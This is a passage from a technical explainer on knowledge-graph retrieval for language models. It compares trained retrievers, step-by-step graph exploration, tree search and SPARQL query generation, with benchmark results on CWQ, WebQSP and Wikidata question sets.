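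RAPL's graph neural network treats each triple as a single unit and links it to every triple that starts with the entity it ends with. For example, it links (Colosseum, country, Italy) to (Italy, currency, euro). This helps particularly with Freebase, where many entities in the middle of a path have a code but no name. Such an entity gives an encoder no text, but the triple containing it still has a relation and usually a named entity.

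The retriever builds a path one triple at a time, so it could miss a path whose early triples don't look promising, the same problem as with pruning after the first hop. RAPL therefore also passes information backwards, so that the vector for the Colosseum triple reflects the currency triple that follows it. Without this step, Hit on CWQ fell from 68.0% to 61.0%.

With GPT-4o-mini, RAPL reached 69.3% on CWQ using about 52 triples per question, while SubgraphRAG reached 62.0% using 100. The gain was larger with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which had an F1 score of 56.8 with RAPL and 47.2 with SubgraphRAG. With GPT-4o, RAPL's F1 score was slightly lower than SubgraphRAG's (58.8 compared with 59.1). Yao and colleagues suggest that a strong model can ignore irrelevant triples and benefits more from a broader selection.

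### Do trained retrievers work on new questions and new graphs?

KAPING needs no training, so a developer can use it on any graph whose entities and relations have readable names. A trained retriever may have learned patterns that hold only for the questions or the graph in its training data. Mavromatis and Karypis acknowledge this weakness in graph neural networks and suggest combining them with language-based retrievers.

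Researchers often test generalization by training on WebQSP and testing on CWQ. SubgraphRAG's F1 score with GPT-4o-mini then falls from 54.1 to 44.7, a drop of 17.4%, while RAPL's falls from 58.1 to 56.3, a drop of 3.1%. RAPL has a clear advantage here, but the test covers only new questions, since both datasets use the same knowledge graph, Freebase. Many of the questions are not very new, though. Li and colleagues found that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and vice versa.

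KGFR, the retriever by Cui and colleagues that uses written descriptions of relations, is designed for graphs it wasn't trained on. It is also a graph neural network, but it doesn't use the names of entities. Topic entities start with a vector of ones and all other entities with a vector of zeros. The network's output for an entity therefore depends only on the question, the descriptions of the relations around the entity, and how the entity is connected to the topic entities. All of these are available for a new graph without further training.

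KGFR then gives the language model its 20 best candidates, along with supporting triples and paths. The model can request further searches, up to three rounds in total, so the full system's results are not due to the retriever alone. Cui and colleagues also ran the retriever without a language model. It placed a correct answer in its top ten for 74.7% of the CWQ questions, but ranked one first for only 49.7%. When Alibaba's Qwen-max chose the answers, the first one was correct for 63.6%.

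Training KGFR on WebQSP instead of CWQ lowered the full system's F1 score on CWQ from 61.6 to 57.6. The version trained on CWQ scored 80.2% on 1,000 questions from GrailQA, which covers other subject areas but, like CWQ, is based on Freebase. Two systems in which the language model explores the graph itself scored 76.5% and 68.7% on the same questions.

Other tests used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and a graph that combined two medical databases. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the language model only had to pick the most likely option, which is easier than finding an answer among thousands of entities. All the language models did better with KGFR than without it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o-mini with KGFR answered 80.2% correctly. The best earlier graph-based system in the comparison answered 39.5% correctly, but much of that difference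 probably comes from the newer language model.

One of the ConceptNet tests, ExplaGraphs, comes close to comparing a selection of facts with the whole neighbourhood. The model has to decide whether one argument supports or contradicts another, and each background graph is small enough to fit in a prompt. Qwen-max was right 92.1% of the time with the whole graph in the prompt and 94.3% with KGFR. When the researchers switched off retrieval but kept the rest of the system, accuracy was 93.3%, so selecting facts added only about one percentage point. These graphs are far smaller than the neighbourhood of a country in Wikidata.

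The written descriptions of relations are meant to make KGFR work across graphs, but Cui and colleagues tested their effect on only two of the study's seven question sets. Replacing the descriptions with the original relation names lowered F1 by 3.1 points on WebQSP and 0.4 points on CWQ. Both sets use Freebase, whose relation names are fairly readable, so the descriptions may matter more in Wikidata, which uses codes for its relations. None of the seven sets uses Wikidata.

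## What happens when the model explores the graph step by step?

KAPING and the trained retrievers select facts before the language model receives any of them. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model select facts one hop at a time, so that what it finds at one hop can guide its choice at the next. The method needs no training. Its main weakness is that it can discard the right path before anything shows that the path is useful, and much of the later research on exploring graphs tries to fix this.

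### The Think-on-Graph algorithm

Two settings control the search. *N* is the number of paths the program keeps at each step, and *D* is the largest number of hops it will follow. Sun and colleagues set both to 3. A search runs like this:

1. The model reads the question and picks out up to *N* topic entities.
2. The program looks up every relation that leads out of or into these entities.
3. The model scores the relations by how much they could contribute to the answer, and the program keeps the best *N*.
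4. The program follows each of these relations and fetches the entities at the other end.
5. The model scores the entities in the same way, and the program again keeps the best *N* paths.
6. The model judges whether these paths, together with its own knowledge, are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer. If not, the program returns to step 2 and continues from the new entities.

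If the paths are still not enough after *D* hops, the model answers from memory.

Scoring relations before entities keeps the lists short. China may have millions of triples with the relation "citizens", but the relation takes up only one line in the list, so the model can reject it without reading any citizens' names. The program fills in the codes in ready-made SPARQL queries, so the model doesn't have to write any.

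Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. The search starts at Canberra, and the model keeps three of the city's relations, which gives these paths:

- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Canberra, country, Australia)
- (Canberra, territory, Australian Capital Territory)

Each relation leads to only one entity, so there is nothing to prune in step 5. None of the paths includes a party, so the search continues from the new entities and finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, and a database query that relied on one would have returned nothing. But the model learned Albanese's party in training, so it can give the correct answer.

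Sun and colleagues also tested a relation-only variant that doesn't score entities. It shows the model all the entities it has found and, if the search has to continue, picks *N* of them at random. They reasoned that entities reached through the same relation are usually of the same kind, so the model can use any of them to see which relations are available next.

### How accurate was it?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three models with and without Think-on-Graph, using the better of the method's two variants in each case. The graph was Freebase. Without it, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

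| Model | CWQ, no graph | CWQ, with graph | WebQSP, no graph | WebQSP, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 39.1 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.8 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 82.6 |

GPT-4 gained the most on both sets, whereas the largest models had gained little from KAPING. This is probably because the model now also conducts the search, so a better model finds better facts. Llama 2 with the graph did better than GPT-4 without it, though only slightly on WebQSP.

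In 2023 these were strong results for a method without training. The best trained system in the comparison scored 70.4% on CWQ and 82.1% on WebQSP. Think-on-Graph did less well on SimpleQuestions, where exploring step by step helps little because each answer is only one hop away. With GPT-4 it scored 66.7%, compared with 85.8% for a trained system.

Sun and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using ChatGPT and 1,000 questions from each set. The number of paths mattered most. With three paths, the system answered 58.8% of the CWQ questions correctly. When the model saw only the highest-scoring path at each step, this fell to 30.1%, below the 37.6% it achieved without any graph. This was probably because one early mistake left the model with only misleading facts.

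They also replaced the model's scoring with similarity ranking like KAPING's, using the SentenceBERT encoder. Accuracy on CWQ fell from 58.8% to 51.7%, leaving about two thirds of the gain over using no graph. On WebQSP it fell from 76.2% to 66.3%, leaving less than a third.

The size of the gain also depended on the graph. On CWQ, the plain variant gained 21.2 percentage points with Freebase and 17.3 with Wikidata. On WebQSP, it gained 14.2 points with Freebase and only 6.6 with Wikidata. Both question sets come from Freebase, which gives that graph an advantage. Sun and colleagues add that a graph as large as Wikidata is harder to search and prune.

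The search sometimes reached a correct answer without taking the expected route. On average across three question sets, 30% of correctly answered questions had paths with exactly the relations that the question writers had recorded, while 21% had paths with none of them. Some of these paths may be valid alternatives, and other answers may be lucky guesses.

### Why early pruning does lasting damage

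Once the program drops a path, the algorithm has no way to restore it. Suppose the graph lists 40 songs by singer A in the earlier question about which of them won award B, and the program keeps only three after the first hop. If the choice is no better than chance, the right song has a 7.5% chance (3 in 40) of being kept. If it is dropped, searching deeper doesn't help, because every later hop starts from a wrong song. Widening the search raises the probability only in proportion to the number of songs kept, so keeping ten would raise it to 25%.

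The model might choose a song because it learned in training that the song won the award, but then the graph adds little. The program can also start from the award, since the question also names it. This works if only a few songs have won the award, but a major award may have hundreds of winners.

Hong and colleagues found the same problem in a real CWQ-style question, which asks for the leader of the country whose national anthem is "Libya, Libya, Libya". Freebase links Libya to its leaders indirectly, through several entities that have a code but no name, such as m.011n4mp5. Each entity represents one person's time in office, and only the next hop shows that this one belongs to the prime minister, Abdullah al-Thani. A hop-by-hop search found the codes but never reached the name, and the model answered "Unknown". The model has little chance of choosing well among these entities when it can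 see only their codes.

Hong and colleagues sorted the failures of earlier graph-searching methods by hand and found that the most common was an early wrong choice that led the search away from the answer. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "search space truncation bias" in *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*.

### Planning the relations first

One remedy is to decide on a sequence of relations before looking at any entities. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is the child of Alice?" The language model writes a plan, "married to" followed by "father of". The program then follows these relations from Alice and finds that she is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie. The language model receives this path and answers "Charlie".

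The method treats the probability of an answer as a sum over possible plans:

*P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) × *P*(*z* | *q*)

Here *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *G* the graph and *z* a plan. The last part is the probability that the model writes plan *z* for this question. The part before it is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, given the paths that match the plan. In practice, the model writes only a few plans, and the program collects every path that matches one of them.

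In the song example, a plan such as "performed" followed by "award won" would retrieve all 40 songs along with their awards. The program doesn't have to choose among the songs after the first hop, so it can't drop the right one at that point. But the list may be long, and the model still has to find the right path in it.

Planning in relations is practical because a graph has far fewer relations than entities, and they change less often. The copy of Freebase that Luo and colleagues used has about 88 million entities but only 20,000 relations. However, a language model's plan may use relations that a particular graph doesn't contain, so Luo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the shortest paths between topic entities and known answers, the same kind of examples that SubgraphRAG learns from. The trained model scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. These scores are higher than Think-on-Graph's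 with Llama 2 70B, a model ten times larger, but Think-on-Graph had no training on these question sets.

A plan can also be wrong, and the program can't change it after seeing what the graph contains. Even the example about Alice has a flaw, because Bob could have a child from an earlier marriage. Training on shortest paths can teach the model this sort of shortcut, as Yao and colleagues found with their question about Tupac's film role.

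Shi and colleagues replace the single chain of relations with a more structured plan, then have the model refine its first answer using facts from the graph. They report gains of 7.3 points on WebQSP and 10.1 points on CWQ with GPT-3.5.

### Going back after a wrong turn

A system can try to correct mistakes rather than avoid them. In *Plan-on-Graph*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods for fixing the breadth of the search in advance and for depending on the model never choosing a wrong path. Their system splits the question into smaller objectives and lets the number of paths vary. It also keeps a record of what it has found, which the model regularly reviews to decide whether to continue or go back and try another path.

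Plan-on-Graph outscored Think-on-Graph on CWQ by 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points with three models. It scored 63.2% with GPT-3.5 and 75.0% with GPT-4, compared with 58.9% and 69.5% for Think-on-Graph. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested both systems with GPT-4o-mini in *ProgRAG* and measured 63.5% for Plan-on-Graph and 59.0% for Think-on-Graph.

Self-correction works only if the model detects a problem. Park and colleagues argue that models judge poorly whether they have enough evidence, so they often stop too early or continue for too long. Their system, ProgRAG, relies less on this judgement. It splits the question into a chain of sub-questions, most of which need only one hop, and the number of sub-questions determines the number of search steps. At each step, small trained retrievers rank the relations and triples, and the language model chooses from the highest-ranked ones. If the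 model finds no plausible answer to a sub-question, ProgRAG returns to relations it retrieved earlier but did not use.

Splitting the question made the largest difference. With Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, ProgRAG answered 73.7% of CWQ questions correctly, but 51.1% when Park and colleagues removed this step.

They also broke down the CWQ results by question type. In this comparison, the two older systems used GPT-4o-mini, while ProgRAG used Gemma 2 9B.

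| Type of question | Questions | Think-on-Graph | Plan-on-Graph | ProgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (a chain of hops) | 1,546 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| Conjunction (several conditions) | 1,575 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 76.6 |
| Comparative (such as "larger than") | 213 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 75.6 |
| Superlative (such as "the largest") | 197 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 70.6 |

Searches that prune are prone to errors on superlative questions. To find the largest of 40 cities, a system needs the sizes of all 40, but pruning might leave it with only three. Pruning probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty, though, because ProgRAG's advantage on these questions depends on how it presents the facts.

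ProgRAG gives the model each complete path along with every shorter path that forms its beginning. This helps when the answer is in the middle of the path. For example, Sun and colleagues used a question about who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian. The full path runs from Miller through Shakespeare to Lucian, and the answer is Shakespeare. When Park and colleagues left out the shorter paths, ProgRAG's accuracy on superlative questions fell from 70.6% to 29.4%, below Think-on-Graph's. The older systems may therefore have had the right facts for some of these questions without the model recognising the answer.

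### Tree search with rewards

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Long, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents RTSoG, a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique borrowed from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The search keeps all the paths it has explored in a tree and chooses again in each round which one to extend, so it can return to a path that looked weak earlier.

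In each round, the program starts at the topic entity and moves down the tree, always choosing the branch with the highest value of

*Q* / *N* + *c* × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

where *Q* is the branch's reward, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the entity above it, and *c* is a fixed weight. The first part favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has visited the entity above ten times. A branch with eight of those visits gets about 0.54 from the second part, while a branch with only one visit gets 1.52. The neglected branch wins unless its reward is much lower.

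At the end of the chosen branch, the language model selects up to seven relations and, for each one, the most promising entity. It scores the extended paths by how likely they are to answer the question or one of its sub-questions. The program then uses these scores to update the reward of every entity on the way back to the start. A good fact found three hops out therefore raises the value of the choices that led to it, and the search returns to that area. After 18 or 24 rounds, depending on the question set, the ten best paths go to a final check, and the model answers from those that pass.

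After each extension, the model also checks whether the path already answers the question, so the search can stop. In an example from Long and colleagues, a system without this check was asked which university the American football player Russell Wilson attended. It found the University of Wisconsin–Madison but continued to an unnamed entity and gave that entity's code as the answer. The check improved accuracy by 7.4 points on the WebQSP question set and 9.8 points on CWQ.

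With GPT-4, RTSoG scored 94.3% on WebQSP and 82.8% on CWQ, well above Plan-on-Graph's 87.3% and 75.0%. It did nearly as well with Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model whose weights are public, scoring 92.2% and 78.9%.

RTSoG doesn't fully solve the problem of the 40 songs. For each relation, it adds only the highest-scoring entity to the tree, so the search could not go back and try the other 39 songs. It recovers better from a poor choice of relation than from a poor choice among similar entities.

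### Passing relevance back from distant triples

Foresight-over-Graph (Hong and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead before selecting which triples to discard. The language model splits the question into sub-questions, and the program then expands the graph up to three hops from the topic entities. A small neural network scores every triple the program reaches, and the program drops only those that score 0.1 or less. In the song example, it would probably keep all 40 songs at this stage.

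The program then sends information from the most distant entities back towards the start. Every triple passes a message to the entity that is closer to the topic entity:

*m* = *h* + MLP([*h*, *z*])

Here *h* is a vector for the more distant entity, and *z* is one that describes the triple in light of the question. The closer entity adds a weighted sum of its incoming messages to its own vector, then passes on a message. Once the messages reach the start, the network scores all the triples again.

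The second round of scoring can distinguish the songs. The triple that links one song to award B fits the question well, and its message changes that song's vector. The triple between the singer and this song can now score higher than the other 39, which received no such message. Only triples that score above 0.7 go to the language model, so the strict selection happens after the program has processed triples further out in the graph. RAPL also passes information backwards, but it then builds its paths without the language model.

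The language model reads these triples and stores the useful ones in a memory. It then either answers or writes new sub-questions for another round. A triple that scored too low in one round can reappear in the next. But if the language model explicitly rejects a triple, the program hides it for good, even if the rejection was a mistake.

With GPT-4, Foresight-over-Graph reached a Hit of 87.44% on CWQ, 12.44 percentage points above Plan-on-Graph, the best earlier method in Hong and colleagues' comparison. Their abstract reports this as an improvement of 16.58%, which is relative to Plan-on-Graph's score of 75.00%.

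The backward messages account for a large part of the result. When the researchers removed them, Hit with GPT-4o fell from 87.03% to 78.61% on CWQ. On WebQSP, where most answers are closer to the start, it fell only from 91.63% to 89.27%. The CWQ score without the messages is still above Plan-on-Graph's, so other parts of the system, or the newer language model, must also contribute.

The comparison leaves out RTSoG, which had already scored 82.8% on CWQ with GPT-4 in 2025. The table adds RTSoG and each system's results with GPT-4o-mini. Park and colleagues produced the GPT-4o-mini figures for the two oldest systems in their own tests.

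| System | Training on these question sets | WebQSP, GPT-4o-mini | CWQ, GPT-4o-mini | CWQ, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | none | 77.0 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | none | 83.2 | 63.5 | 75.0 |
| ProgRAG | retrievers | 90.4 | 73.3 | not tested |
| RTSoG | none | 93.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Foresight-over-Graph | triple scorer | 88.7 | 82.3 | 87.4 |

Foresight-over-Graph has a smaller lead over RTSoG on CWQ, less than five points with GPT-4 and less than one point with GPT-4o-mini. RTSoG is ahead on WebQSP. These differences are approximate because the teams did not all count correct answers the same way. Foresight-over-Graph's figures are for Hit, and its CWQ score with GPT-4o-mini falls from 82.3% to 73.5% when only the first answer counts.

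The comparison is also uneven because Hong and colleagues trained the scorer on triples from known answer paths, separately for each question set, while Plan-on-Graph and RTSoG had no such examples. They have not tested the system on other kinds of graph, and they name medicine and law as areas for future work. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from the method.

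### Letting the model choose its own steps

All of these systems follow a fixed routine that sets when the model chooses relations, chooses entities and reviews its progress. A more capable model may need less guidance. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) compared a routine of searching and pruning, similar to Think-on-Graph's, with an agent, where the model decides what to do next. The agent could take four actions: search for an entity by name or description, read a piece of information about it, list its neighbours along one relation, or count them.

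The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on seven graphs from GRBench, a test that covers specialist areas such as healthcare and literature. The agent did better than the fixed routine on most of the graphs. The agent benefited from more steps, while the routine found relevant facts quickly but was less accurate in the end.

Exploring several possibilities still helped, as it had in Think-on-Graph's test with a single path. The model did best when it proposed three next steps at a time and continued with the most promising ones. Merging separate lines of reasoning did not significantly improve the results further. The tests mainly measured how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer, which is less reliable than checking whether the answer is correct, but GPT-4o also graded the answers.

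An agent of this kind learns how to search only from its instructions. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train language models to search a graph, rewarding them for good results.

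## Can the model query the graph database directly?

A graph database can answer the *Poseidon* question in one step if it receives the right query. Methods like KAPING and Think-on-Graph make little use of this ability, because they send the database only short, ready-made lookups, and then a scoring program or the language model selects which results to keep. Alternatively, the model can translate the whole question into SPARQL, and the database can run the search.

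### A query for the *Poseidon* question

For Wikidata, the question "Which member of Black Eyed Peas appeared in Poseidon?" could become this query:

```
SELECT ?name WHERE {
  wd:BLACK_EYED_PEAS wdt:P527 ?person .
  wd:POSEIDON_FILM wdt:P161 ?person .
  ?person rdfs:label ?name .
  FILTER (LANG(?name) = "en")
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, which the database fills in. Names in capitals stand for the entities' codes.

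1. The first line tells the database to return every value of *name* that fits all the lines inside the braces.
2. The second line is a triple with a blank in place of its object. P527 is Wikidata's code for "has part", so *person* can be any member of the band.
3. The third line uses P161, the code for "cast member". It contains the same variable, so the database keeps only people who are in both the band and the film.
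4. The fourth line looks up the person's name, because the database would otherwise return a code.
5. The fifth line keeps only the English name, since Wikidata stores names in many languages.

The database returns "Fergie". Kim Hill fits the second line but not the third, so she drops out.

### Joins, counts and sorting

A join combines two patterns through a shared variable. A step-by-step search may have to prune singer A's 40 songs before it reaches any information about awards. A query that joins one line for the singer with one for award B checks all 40 songs, without first narrowing them to the most promising ones.

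A database can also count and sort. If the first line of the query above began with `SELECT (COUNT(?person) AS ?number)`, the database would return the number of matches instead of their names. To find the largest of 40 cities, a query can end with `ORDER BY DESC(?population) LIMIT 1`, which sorts all 40 by population and keeps the top one. Think-on-Graph did worst on questions of this kind. A query can also return thousands of answers without leaving any out, as long as the graph contains them all.

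People who write their own queries often sort, count or otherwise combine the results. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) contains 335,000 cleaned-up versions of queries that people sent to Wikidata's public service in 2017 and 2018. About 20% sort their results, and 12% count them or combine them in some other way. In WikiWebQuestions, a version of WebQSP for Wikidata, the figures are 2.9% and 0.1%. WebQSP's questions come from Google's search suggestions, so they may be closer to what most people ask a chatbot, but a test made up of them rarely requires the operations that databases are good at.

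### How queries go wrong

*GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) uses the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" to show how much a query writer needs to know. Wikidata records officeholders with the relation "position held" and adds the start and end dates as qualifiers, which have their own codes. "Governor of Ohio" is a single entity, Q17989863, rather than a combination of "governor" and "Ohio". The query also has to require that the term began by 31 December 2011 and either ended after that date or hasn't ended yet.

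Language models learn SPARQL's grammar and Wikidata's common constructions in training, but Walter and Bast write that a model without assistance will almost certainly get the code for "governor of Ohio" wrong. Wikidata has 2.2 billion different subjects, far too many for a model to memorise. If the wrong code belongs to another entity, the database runs the query without reporting an error.

Models also use relations in their queries that the graph doesn't have. *CacheRAG* (Sun and Chen, 2026) gives the example "Who are the characters in J. K. Rowling's latest magic novel?" A model might look for novels whose "topic" is magic, but the graph stores this information under "genre" and has no "topic" relation, so the query returns nothing.

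A query that returns the wrong answer can be worse than one that returns nothing, because the answer may look plausible. If the model leaves out the "magic" condition, the query is still valid and correctly finds Rowling's latest novel, *The Hallmarked Man*, but that is a crime story, not the book the user asked about. The Ohio query can go wrong in a similar way. If it requires the governor's term to have an end date, it works for 2011, but for today's date it leaves out the current governor, whose term has no end date yet.

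An empty result at least suggests a problem, but it doesn't show the cause. The query may contain a wrong code or follow a relation in the wrong direction, or the graph may lack the fact or store it in an unexpected way. For example, DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, links a paper to the papers it cites only through a second identifier for the paper. GRASP's models searched for a direct link and didn't find one.

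Time-outs seem to matter less, at least for test questions. GRASP stops a query after 60 seconds, which is about the same limit as Wikidata's public service. Walter and Bast found that longer limits did not improve results significantly.

### Running the query and revising it

GRASP lets the model explore the graph before and while it writes a query. The model can search for entities and relations by name, list triples, and test queries. For the *Poseidon* question, it might search for "Poseidon" and get both the god and the film, with short descriptions that distinguish them. It could then search the film's relations for one like "appeared in" and find "cast member". If its first query returned nothing, it could list some of the band's triples, find "has part", and try again.

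When a result has more than ten rows, the model receives only the first five and the last five. This is enough to judge whether the query works, and the final query still returns every row. Think-on-Graph's model, by contrast, has to write its answer from the few paths it has kept.

Walter and Bast tested how much the search functions matter by removing them, so that the model could only run queries. With Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, the standard search functions raised GRASP's F1 score from 43.8 to 61.7 on QALD-10, a set of expert-annotated Wikidata questions, and from 6.5 to 29.9 on CWQ. The model therefore needs a way to look up the codes, in addition to running queries and reading the results.

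GRASP can also review a query before accepting it. The same language model receives the finished query and the rules for writing one, but not the steps that produced it, and decides whether the query needs more work. It can send a query back at most twice. With GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, the review raised the score on CWQ from 44.2 to 58.5 and on WebQSP from 52.1 to 62.2. The effect on Wikidata questions was small, and the QALD-10 score fell by about two points.

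These checks don't stop the model from inventing relations. Walter and Bast found that the model often skips the relation search and makes up a code, even after several queries have failed. In early trials, it helped to return an error message whenever a query contained a code that no search had found.

### How well do these systems do on Wikidata?

The table shows F1 scores on three sets of Wikidata questions. The hardest set, SPINACH, comes from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries. SPINACH is also the name of a 2024 system built specifically for Wikidata. Neither that system nor GRASP was trained on the questions, but GRISP, a newer system, was trained on pairs of questions and queries.

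| System | QALD-10 | WikiWebQuestions | SPINACH questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINACH | 71.0 | 68.3 | 39.2 |
| GRASP, GPT-4.1 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 40.8 |
| GRASP with review, GPT-4.1 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 42.6 |
| GRASP, Qwen2.5 72B | 61.7 | 68.7 | 27.6 |
| GRASP, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.3 | 37.0 | not tested |
| GRISP, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 | 54.5 | 29.4 |

GRASP's lead over SPINACH on QALD-10 is too small to show that it is better, since Walter and Bast used at most 200 questions from each set. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 82.3 on QALD-10, but on only 100 questions, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 on WikiWebQuestions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

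GRISP's scores in the table come from a version trained on the pairs from Wikidata's query logs. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on the SPINACH questions than GRASP did with a model ten times larger. Another version, trained on older question sets, scored 78.2 on WikiWebQuestions but only 4.1 on the SPINACH questions.

Part of that gap comes from how F1 works. In their paper on the query logs, Walter and Bast had GPT-4.1 mini compare the two versions' queries without access to the official answers. On WikiWebQuestions, it picked the version trained on the logs for 51% of questions and the other version for 33%, even though the other version had the higher F1 score. Models seem to score higher on the older sets if they have learned those sets' particular ways of writing queries, and a sensible query that follows a different convention can lose points.

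### Graphs that a model has never encountered

Wikidata is a relatively easy case in one respect, because models learn a lot about its structure in training. A company's own graph or a specialist scientific one may use relations that no model learned in training. GRASP can search such a graph, but it first needs an index of all the graph's entities, which for DBLP has 141 million entries.

*KGVoyager* (Wisam and Li, 2026) avoids the large index by indexing only a graph's classes, the types of things it contains, such as "publication" and "conference". DBLP has 35 of them. The model first finds the right class and then searches for the entity within it. Wisam and Li tried to build both kinds of index for 28 public graphs with the graphs' existing database software. The class index worked for 68% of the graphs and the full index for 21%.

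In one example, KGVoyager's model was asked how many papers Jake Grozdanovski has published at a software conference. It found the codes for the author and the conference, but its search for "published" returned only relations for journals and books. It then looked at the triples around the conference and found "publishedInStream", the relation that links papers to the conference. It used this relation to write a query that counts the papers, and the database returned 1. The whole process took ten calls to the graph tools.

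Wisam and Li compared the two systems on four specialist graphs, using four language models and always giving GRASP its full index. KGVoyager's F1 score averaged 64.6 and GRASP's averaged 60.9. The choice of model made a much larger difference. On a graph about carbon in soil, KGVoyager scored 85.4 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 46.9 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. The weaker model also depended more on the tools. Removing the function that shows the triples around an entity lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 1.5. KGVoyager does not work with Wikidata, which has its own way of recording classes.

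Some systems use more information about the graphs they query. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, SPARQL-LLM, ranked first of eight in that competition. The public can also use it to ask questions about several linked biology databases.

### Reusing earlier queries

Models write better queries when they have examples to follow. Walter and Bast gave GPT-4.1 mini three question-and-query pairs whose questions resembled the new one, which raised its WebQSP score from 46.1 to 71.0. Three random pairs raised it only to 57.4. But someone has to write these examples, and a new graph usually has none.

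CacheRAG collects its own examples. After answering a question, it stores the question and the plan it used, which consists of the queries or other lookups that found the facts. For a new question, it retrieves five earlier plans and shows them to the model. The model can then answer a question about film awards by following the same route as for an earlier question, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's other films, even though the names are different.

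Five nearly identical examples would teach the model little, so CacheRAG also looks for variety. It selects plans one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

*λ* × Sim(*Q*, *Q*ⱼ) − (1 − *λ*) × max Sim(*Q*ⱼ, *Q*ₖ)

Here *Q* is the new question, *Q*ⱼ is the stored question being considered, and *Q*ₖ is any question already selected. Sim measures how similar two questions are, and *λ* is 0.5 by default. For example, a stored question with a similarity of 0.8 to the new question and 0.9 to one already selected scores 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. Another, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so it is chosen over the first.

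CacheRAG writes a plan in two steps to prevent invented relations. The model first lists the entity and the conditions in plain words, such as "J. K. Rowling", "novel" and "magic". The program then fetches the relations the graph has around that entity, and the model picks from those. If the results are not enough, the program extends the search by up to three hops and also looks at neighbouring triples.

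Sun and Chen tested CacheRAG on CRAG, a question set that covers fields such as film, music and sport. It answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier system. Reusing plans explains only a small part of this lead. CacheRAG still answered 78.1% correctly with a fixed set of examples instead of stored plans, but only 58.3% without the additional hops. The plans in this test were calls to ready-made lookup functions rather than SPARQL queries.

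CacheRAG did use SPARQL on three other question sets, and its first answer was correct for 58.7% of questions in QALD-10, 84.0% in WebQSP and 73.6% in CWQ. Sun and Chen describe these as the best results so far, but their comparison leaves out GRASP, which scored 72.5 on QALD-10 in 2025. The two QALD-10 scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different measures and language models. CacheRAG also stores a plan automatically if the model judges that the plan found enough facts, so one that led to a wrong answer could become an example for later questions.

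### Combining queries with other searches

BYOKG-RAG, the Amazon system by Mavromatis and colleagues, combines a database query with other ways of searching the graph. In a single call, the language model writes the entities in the question, some likely chains of relations, a database query and a draft answer. The program then runs the query, follows the chains, and looks for the shortest paths between the question's entities and the draft answer. It also explores the graph step by step, much as Think-on-Graph does. A wrong draft answer does little harm, because the system uses it only to decide where to search.

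The model reads everything the program has found and can then start another round of searching. When the question was in which years Stan Kasten's organization won the World Series, the program first found that Kasten was a leader of the Los Angeles Dodgers. In the second round, it started from the Dodgers and found their championships.

The table compares the combined system with some of its parts, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. CronQuestions contains questions about dates, with facts from part of Wikidata, and Northwind is a sample database of company records. The queries are in openCypher, which has much the same purpose as SPARQL but is for another type of graph database.

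| Facts given to the model | CWQ | CronQuestions | Northwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Query results | 54.3 | 19.2 | 55.3 |
| Step-by-step exploration | 69.3 | 57.3 | 3.4 |
| BYOKG-RAG | 73.6 | 65.5 | 64.9 |

On Northwind, queries were almost the only method that worked, probably because its questions come from a collection designed to test query writing. On CWQ and CronQuestions, queries added almost nothing. The model wrote them without GRASP's search functions, so many probably contained wrong names or returned no results. The combined system did best in all three tests.

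### Agents that call graph tools

GRASP and KGVoyager are both agents, and in such systems every search result normally goes into the model's prompt and stays there. This works for short searches, but a search through a country or a popular sport can return thousands of triples. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when a program stores the results and the model reads only the parts it needs.

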